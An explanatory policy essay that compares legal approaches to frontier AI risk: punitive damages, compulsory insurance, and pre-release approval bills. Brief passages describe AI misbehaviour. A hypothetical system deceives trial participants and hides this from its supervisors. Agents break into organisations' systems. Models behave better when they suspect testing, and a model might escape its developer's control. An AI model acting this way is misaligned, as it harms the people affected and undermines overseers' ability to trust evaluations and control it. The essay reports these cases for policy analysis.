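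In his main example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who sue for $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

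The $2 billion is the right amount only if a system this dangerous is almost certain to cause a smaller accident that ends in court. In AXRP, Weil speaks of spreading the expected harm over all such cases, a step that his simple example leaves out. Let c be the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and w the chance that a smaller case reaches court first. The developer then faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages are

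D = cH / w

The award has to be $20 billion if only one such system in ten leads to a lawsuit, and $200 billion if only one in a hundred does. A developer with assets of $100 billion could not pay the larger award, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

It also returns when the catastrophe is more likely or worse. Weil mentions a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction as a risk that punitive damages should cover. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so that chance has an expected cost of $80 billion. A chance of one in 100,000 would have an expected cost of $800 billion. Punitive damages work best for very unlikely catastrophes, and Weil accepts that they would not work for a system with a 50% chance of causing one.

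The proposal could still give developers much more reason to take care. With ordinary damages, a developer with $100 billion and a 0.2% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected loss of only $200 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying a $20 billion award would add $2 billion.

### The 145 to 1 precedent

An American court probably could not uphold the awards in Weil's example today. Each participant's punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a customer who had caused a fatal car crash, and had assured him that his assets were safe. The trial judgment against him was more than three times his insurance cover. State Farm eventually paid it, but Campbell and his wife sued the company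 for fraud and emotional distress, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

The justices ruled six to three that the punitive award was unconstitutional. They set no exact limit but said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. At nine to one, the participants in Weil's example could receive $900,000 each, or $90 million altogether, which is 4.5% of the expected harm. The ratio can be higher if an especially bad act causes little financial loss, or if the injury is hard to detect. But when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one.

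Weil's best reply is that courts may consider potential harm. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiffs far more. But that potential harm was to the plaintiffs themselves, while most of Weil's $2 billion represents danger to people outside the lawsuit. In a 2007 tobacco case, the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

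The Utah court had justified the award partly by saying that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument in the 1990s, that a firm caught one time in ten should pay ten times the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court replied to the Utah court that the chance of escaping punishment had little to do with what the Campbells had suffered.

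State law is a second obstacle for Weil because it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. He told AXRP that courts were unlikely to change this rule for him when they had not changed it for Polinsky and Shavell, "much more prestigious people than I am". He would prefer a statute, which could remove the requirement and warn developers what they might owe. The warning would partly answer the Court's concern about fair notice. Because courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, the statute could also authorise equally large penalties. But a state that could impose such penalties could also have a regulator collect them without waiting for someone to be injured.

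### A main role or a supporting one

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law a smaller role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They see it as filling the gap until legislators create a regulator, and as a useful addition afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil wrote his "centerpiece" article in reply to them.

Their objection about causation is that a victim may not be able to trace an injury to a developer. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, and several companies may have modified the system before the thief used it. Weil expects AI harms to be traceable enough for lawsuits, though not perfectly. Experience since then supports both sides. Families suing over chatbots have written records of the conversations, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's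 models broke into did not know about the break-ins until the company told them.

Some harms would exceed a firm's assets, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability simply because it would be enormous. They regard advance regulation as the obvious remedy, while Weil relies on the punitive damages he proposes. Those damages could address the problem in principle, but under present law the constitutional limit on them removes most of their effect.

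Critics also think courts are too slow. A case can take years or decades, and most defendants settle before a judge makes any new law. Weil agrees that legislators should set the liability rules in advance, since developers are influenced by the expectation of having to pay. This answers the objection, but it means his plan would need legislation, just as a new regulator would. It therefore gives up one of the attractions of tort law, which is that it applies without a statute.

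A further objection is that liability corrects developers' incentives without correcting their beliefs about the risk, so those who most underestimate the danger will be the first to go ahead. This is a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so nobody should release it. Ten developers each estimate the risk and expect to pay for all of the harm. Any developer that puts the chance below 0.5% will release the model, even if the other nine have judged it correctly.

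Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because insurers lose money if they underestimate risk. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy its system. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation. In AXRP he suggests that a regulator could set the cover each system needs by estimating the worst harm the system could do. Officials whose knowledge of AI he doubts would find that difficult, though easier than telling developers how to build a safe system.

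The two sides also disagree about juries. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that jurors can assess highly technical questions, and point out that many expert witnesses would have close ties to the companies. Weil replies that a jury knows how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to write its rules before the failure happens. A regulator can learn from the same failure when it revises its rules, but it has no equivalent of the power that discovery gives an injured person's lawyers.

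Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law because it can adapt to new technology, is harder for an industry to capture, and can push companies to do more than regulations require. Weil accepts that some direct rules may be needed, for example on protecting models from hackers working for hostile governments.

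### Missing and misleading warnings

Weil concedes that his proposal for punitive damages fails if dangerous systems rarely cause smaller accidents first. An AI system might behave well until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe. He doubts this is likely, because a system may have limited goals or may try too early and fail.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents support Weil on this point. The agents acted in ways their developers had not intended and caused little damage, yet similar agents might have entered a hospital's systems. But these near misses have not led to large damages claims. The first suit over the Hugging Face attack asks only for a court order, and the law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. Courts generally award punitive damages only to a plaintiff who has won on some other claim, so a near miss that injures nobody is a poor basis for the penalty Weil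 proposes.

A multibillion-dollar penalty would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide near misses. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may already avoid investigating or recording risks, in case the records help someone prove negligence. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but under Weil's plan the same records would help a jury decide how large a catastrophe the company had risked. The plan would therefore need a rule requiring developers to report incidents.

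Weil's second concession is that developers might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that would lead to a $20 billion award, as well as the 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A filter costing $50 million would reduce the chance of the smaller accident to 1% but do nothing about the catastrophe. Installing it would save the developer $1.8 billion in expected damages. Research costing $500 million would halve both risks and save society $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm. Once the filter is in place, however, the research would save the developer only about $100 million in awards, so it has too little reason to pay for it. (These figures are invented.)

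In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil says punitive damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the kind of harm that occurred would also prevent catastrophic harm. They would be small for an accident that a simple filter would have stopped and large for one that revealed a deceptive system. This is the right principle, but juries would have to judge how two risks are related when researchers disagree about the size of either. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler rule, under which damages increase with the number of warning signs present from a fixed list. Weil thinks this formula is arbitrary and would still leave juries much to decide.

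Tort law does not cover some harms. A distorted election, for example, is hard to sue over. Weil also imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to release something dangerous in a hurry to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta responsible for OpenAI's haste, so he thinks some direct regulation of openly published models may be necessary.

Liability is also harder to apply across national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer would be liable. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible. Regulators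 face the same problem, since a national licensing requirement does not bind a developer abroad.

### Trout's nuclear model

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, based his plan on the liability rules for nuclear power. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he proposed rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer of the frontier model would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a cap. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model. Every developer would have to carry insurance.

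Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because the Price-Anderson Act caps liability and leaves the public to bear any damage above the cap. He thinks this was more defensible for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe. For AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Trout answers that a company can never pay more than it owns, so a cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does. TEPCO could not pay for the Fukushima accident even though Japanese law made its liability unlimited, which supports his argument. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets might be able to cause $1 trillion of harm. Under Shavell's accident function, requiring it to carry $200 billion of insurance would cut the chance of an accident from ten times the ideal level to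 five times, assuming the insurer could observe the developer's precautions.

Trout thinks a liability cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only lead them to scale back their activity. In Shavell's example, a higher cap would keep increasing care. Whether Trout is right therefore depends on how much additional spending would improve safety, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

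Exclusive liability makes insurance simpler because one policy covers each accident. Trout cites research suggesting that developers can usually reduce the danger most cheaply, especially as systems become more autonomous. But thousands of businesses decide what an AI system may do and how closely to supervise it. If none of them could be sued after a catastrophe, they would, like nuclear suppliers, have less reason to be careful.

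Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when inspections, higher premiums for risky companies and insurer-funded safety research offset the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Critics have found that some insurers set premiums too low in order to win business, and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew sceptical lessons for AI from the record of cyber insurance.

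Trout concludes that ordinary commercial policies would do little. He recommends a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophes, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement just by setting up its own insurance subsidiary, because that would leave the risk within the company. Trout's employer could gain from the market he recommends, though he says it did not fund the article.

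A mutual insurer with few members could lead to stricter inspection than the nuclear industry's shared layer of insurance does. If five developers split a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, so each would have a strong reason to watch the others. An American nuclear owner pays only about 1% of the shared cost of an accident for each reactor it owns. But the mutual's inspectors would need to see competing companies' most valuable secrets.

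*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme to cover risks that no private insurer can. A developer would pay a fee before each large training run, based on the estimated chance of various disasters. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the programme would pay respondents whose answers proved more common than respondents had predicted. An expert with private evidence of danger would assume that others had seen it too, and so would expect to earn more by reporting it.

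The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several supporters. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the formula would bring its total to $16 million. A project that received the same $4 million from one developer would get no matching money.

Trout thinks such fees would guide developers better than Weil's damages, which he considers so unpredictable that companies might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. The survey can reveal what experts believe, but it pays them according to one another's answers, so they would earn as much for agreeing on a wrong answer as on a right one.

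| Proposal | When the developer pays | Who estimates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | After a smaller accident | A jury |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | Before any accident, as a premium | An insurer |
| Trout's government programme | Before each training run, as a fee | Experts in a survey |

### Pricing a risk with no loss record

Weil's and Trout's proposals both depend on insurers pricing catastrophes that have never happened. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from a 1982 list of conditions for insurability. For example, losses should occur at random and have an upper limit, and the customer should not know much more about the danger than the insurer. Frontier AI does badly on all of these. Criminals may choose when to misuse a model, losses from a catastrophe have no natural limit, and developers know far more about their systems than any insurer.

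Insurers could learn little about the risk from a few years without a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers operated for five years and none caused a catastrophe. Even if each developer had a 6% annual chance of causing one, there would be about a one in twenty chance of that record. The fair premium for a $10 billion policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $600 million a year.

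Trout expects insurers to work out the possible causes of an accident step by step, as nuclear insurers do. Nuclear engineers can measure how often a pump or a generator fails and combine the results. AI researchers have no comparable figures for how often a system will deceive the people testing it. Near misses could provide some if developers reported them. Insurers covered reactors in 1957 without a loss record, but they covered less than 1% of the property damage in the government's worst-case estimate.

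The amount of cover available is as great a problem as the price. In AXRP, Weil says the largest policies now reach about $10 billion, enough to pay for about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators use. The $200 billion that Trout mentions is twenty times that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore proposes that private insurers and the AI industry pay for the first layers of a catastrophe and the government pay for the rest. In return, the government could demand better security and more openness. The paper describes the government as the third layer of Price-Anderson, but American law only commits Congress to consider what to do about losses above the limit.

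### What insurers have done

In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. One concern was that many customers could suffer losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*). An insurer can easily pay if 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million in unrelated accidents, because about 100 will claim in a normal year. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model, one fault could cost the insurer $10 billion in a day.

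Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Two of them remove cover for bodily injury and property damage. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk's definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. The forms are optional, but policyholders should expect potentially widespread use, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

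By July nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusion forms. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, says that without exclusions, insurers "might just walk away from the risk". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Older policies may already cover AI without mentioning it. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes coverage for almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

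These exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, so they do not prove that insurers would refuse to cover a frontier developer. They may help a specialised market develop, because a business that loses AI cover under its general policy has a reason to buy it separately. Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. But those losses are small and fairly easy to measure. Insurers have made much less visible progress on covering catastrophes, and Weil's and Trout's proposals would both need governments to make developers buy that cover.

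### Useful software and liability bills

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, fears that liability would do more harm than good to software in general. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that American innovation has flourished where the law limits lawsuits, as it does for COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and websites. Software companies disclaim most liability in contracts their customers have to accept. Ball calls software the main source of American growth for two decades and warns that tort liability "could bring that dynamism to a dramatic halt".

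The childhood vaccine shortage shows that lawsuits can drive useful products off the market. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same concern about AI, because developers do not capture all the benefits of their work. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly and still make developers pay for harm. That would be better in theory, but liability would apply to every developer at once, while a subsidy might arrive late or go to the wrong companies. Ball's examples are selective, since cars and aircraft developed in the United States without general immunity from lawsuits.

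Ball concedes that contracts do not help third parties harmed by AI systems. He is not sure how much longer AI should share software's protection from liability, though he would defend that protection for traditional software. The catastrophes that concern Weil would mostly hurt third parties, so he and Ball disagree less about catastrophes than about everyday mistakes.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also expects the courts to restrain AI. Ball quotes him as saying of an AI takeoff that "before it is a real problem, the real problem will be in the courts", and that "No society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" He was predicting that companies will not deploy AI unless someone accepts legal responsibility for it, but he did not say that lawsuits should replace safety rules.

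Some legislators have proposed expanding AI developers' liability, while others have proposed limiting it. California's SB 1047, which Ball describes as a tort liability bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 was closer to Weil's plan, since it would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue under federal law over defective AI systems.

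Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already advised caution about such conditional protection, because a developer that is safe from lawsuits as long as it meets a fixed standard has little reason to exceed it. They also think it is too early to set standards for AI safety.

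## Proposals to approve frontier AI before release

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, but by December 2026 several members of Congress wanted to change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go as far as drug law and forbid release until the developer has approval.

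Approval regulation needs a product that the law can define, a point at which the company must seek permission, tests that predict harm, and an authority able to refuse. Drug and reactor regulators have all of these, at least roughly. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, thought a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on many of the harms, the risks can spread, and many companies share in building and using a model. They left open the possibility of approval regulation later, and wanted governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and develop better tests, which might overcome some of these problems.

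*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and sets out a full approval process, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. It argues that approval suits AI because only a few companies can afford to train dangerous models, and all of them follow similar stages of development. Approval would also make companies share what they know with the government.

### Defining the product

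A regulator could test a frontier model thoroughly before release and still learn little about the version that eventually does harm. A pill in its tenth year on sale is the same chemical at the same dose as the one in the trials, and a reactor is a particular design on a particular site. The danger from a frontier model depends on its weights, the numbers that make up the model, but also on its instructions, its safety filters and the tools it can use. A model with access to a hospital's computers is more dangerous than the same model when it only answers questions. The businesses that buy access make many of these choices, and anyone can alter a model whose weights the developer has published.

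Most proposals instead define the product by the amount of computing used to train it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

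Size is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. In less than three and a half years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^25. *Certified Safe* raises the opposite problem, that a threshold may also catch safe models.

Models also change after release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require a new government review after a substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A new round of training would presumably count. Connecting an approved model to a new tool might increase the danger more without changing the model itself.

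### When a developer would need permission

Frontier AI can do harm before it is released, whereas an untested medicine in a laboratory threatens hardly anyone outside it and a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test used a model that OpenAI had not released. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human supervision and out of regulators' sight. A thief who copies a model's weights could also use them before the release.

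The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a law can easily miss this stage. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. As worded, the bill would not have applied to the attack.

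*Certified Safe* proposes that a company seek approval twice, before training a model and before deploying it. For the first approval, the company would describe the model, estimate how its abilities will develop, and show that its security is adequate. If the regulator authorised the training, the company and regulator would agree during training on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, it would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the company may use it, and the company would have to keep monitoring it.

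A reactor similarly needs a construction permit and then an operating licence, and Fermi 1 showed that the second is harder to refuse once the company has paid for construction. An AI regulator would face the same pressure from a company that had just spent $1 billion on training. *Certified Safe* projected that the largest training run would cost that much by 2027. Agreeing on the requirements before the results are known would help by preventing either side from adjusting the standard to suit the model.

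The first permission would have to rest mostly on plans and security, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, focuses on the next stage and would have government evaluators test a model before the company uses it, even internally. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

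Such limits need definitions that nobody has agreed on. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would apply to a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or only to one whose agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI.

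### Tests that predict harm

A drug trial measures the outcome that matters, in people like those who will take the drug. A test of a frontier model more often measures an ability, such as whether the model can help someone plan a biological attack, and evaluators must infer how much harm will follow. Some users will deliberately look for uses that the evaluators missed. Unlike a drug's side effects, malicious software spreads from one computer to another, so the victims may include people who never used the model.

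Testing before release can also miss rare dangerous behaviour, with potentially worse consequences than for drugs. In a hypothetical example, evaluators run 3,000 test sessions on a model that does something dangerous in one session per 1,000 on average. There is about a 5% chance that they see nothing dangerous. If the released model ran a million sessions a day, the same rate would mean about 1,000 dangerous actions a day. Drug trials miss rare side effects too, but those harm patients one at a time, and the company can withdraw the drug. A single action by an AI system might start a catastrophe, and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

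Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that models misbehaved less often when their written reasoning showed they suspected they were being tested.

There is also no agreed standard that a model must meet to be approved. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a December 2026 panel that legislators must first decide what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, makes almost the same point. Two of the five main challenges it identifies are writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test each one. It urges governments to start on both well before an approval law takes effect.

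Advocates and sceptics agree that the tests need work, and they differ mainly over whether to require approval before better tests exist. An advocate can argue that companies will develop better tests much faster if they cannot sell a model without them. The 1938 drug law worked roughly like this, but suitable toxicity tests already existed then. If no valid test exists, a regulator must either refuse every model or approve models based on paperwork. Courts and customers might then mistake that approval for proof of safety.

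### Who could refuse, and on what evidence

The federal proposals differ in who would examine a model and how the government could stop it.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block it |
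| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend it |

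A power to block a release is weaker than a duty to get approval, because it leaves the burden of proof on the government, and that burden can be heavy. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft would require officials to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The EPA failed to carry a similar burden for asbestos even with decades of victims as evidence, and a government trying to stop a new model would have only test results.

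Anthropic's approach protects developers from arbitrary decisions. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic would itself have to meet the standard it proposes.

Deadlines can shift the burden as well. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed NSA might let models through without completing its reviews. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress removed in 1962.

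If private evaluators did the work, the government would need to hire fewer experts, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one. Keith reports that legislators in Utah are trying to solve this problem. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient.

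*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation as a model by noting that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, which is a warning for AI regulation based on the same model. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be more like the NRC's resident inspectors than like those Boeing employees.

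The SAFE AI Act would also change tort law. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This might help hacked companies, because negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

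The government has already halted access to models without any of these laws. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give agencies access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, which it restored on 1 July (The News, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Under a statute, companies could at least know in advance what they must prove, and could appeal.

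### From disclosure to approval: the existing rules

Governments have so far mostly required developers to publish information about their safety precautions. The table lists measures from weakest to strongest, and none of them requires permission to release a model.

| Measure | Before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | New right to sue for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | No legal duty | Internal and external auditors | None | No |
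| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | State attorney general enforces the duties | $1 million per violation | No, though whistleblowers can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act (enforceable against these developers since August 2026) | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

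The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump. It relies on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, though missing the deadline breaks no law.

A voluntary promise may still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that safety standards already have some legal force, because American judges ask whether precautions were reasonable, not just whether they were customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one. Someone injured by an AI system could similarly use the accord to argue that a careful developer hires an auditor.

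Mondaq's *What To Expect In AI Regulation In 2026* describes SB 53 as the country's first standardised disclosure and governance duties for frontier developers. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and must report serious incidents to the state. But they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the maximum fine for one violation is less than any of them earns in a day.

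New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let approved private bodies certify developers and given certified companies some protection from injury suits.

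The EU's law comes closest to requiring approval before release, but a developer can still release a model first, and the Commission then has to find any problem. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $15 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

### Federal preemption

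Congress has not decided whether a federal law should displace state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself overturn a state law (Mondaq). Political pressure can be more effective. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

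The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. A Senate draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

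A clause of this kind could also affect lawsuits. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated damages claims as state requirements that federal law could displace. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act has a savings clause for generally applicable law. Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive under that clause. A federal approval law without a savings clause would let developers argue, as Monsanto did, that a jury may not second-guess the regulator.

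Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House majority is enough to pass a bill there, but neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. None of the three speakers on the panel Keith covered was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

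### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the largest developers from competition. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Most of the bills therefore exempt smaller developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Exemptions don't make the regulator less likely to be captured, because a few rich companies would still employ most of the people who understand the technology, as power companies did in Japan before Fukushima. However, those same companies already set the rules under self-regulation.

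An administration could also misuse its power to grant licences. An October 2026 opinion article published by Common Dreams calls for federal licensing, compulsory insurance and independent tests, but warns that officials must not use licences to extract favours such as unrestricted military access to AI models. The danger is greatest where officials have wide discretion and no clear standard to apply, as they probably would when licensing began.

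The most familiar objection is that review would delay releases. The FDA's usual ten-month review would be far too slow for companies that release several models a year. The 30 to 60 days in the American AI Security Act would delay releases much less, though even a short delay could matter if a model helps researchers find medicines or companies repair software flaws. A faster review also gives evaluators less time to find problems, and neither Congress nor researchers know how long a useful evaluation takes.

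The government would need experts as well. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group and wants stronger regulation, told the panel he doubted that existing agencies have enough expertise. Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The shortage would matter less if only a few models a year needed review, and AI companies could pay fees to fund the reviews, as drug companies do. But an agency would still have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

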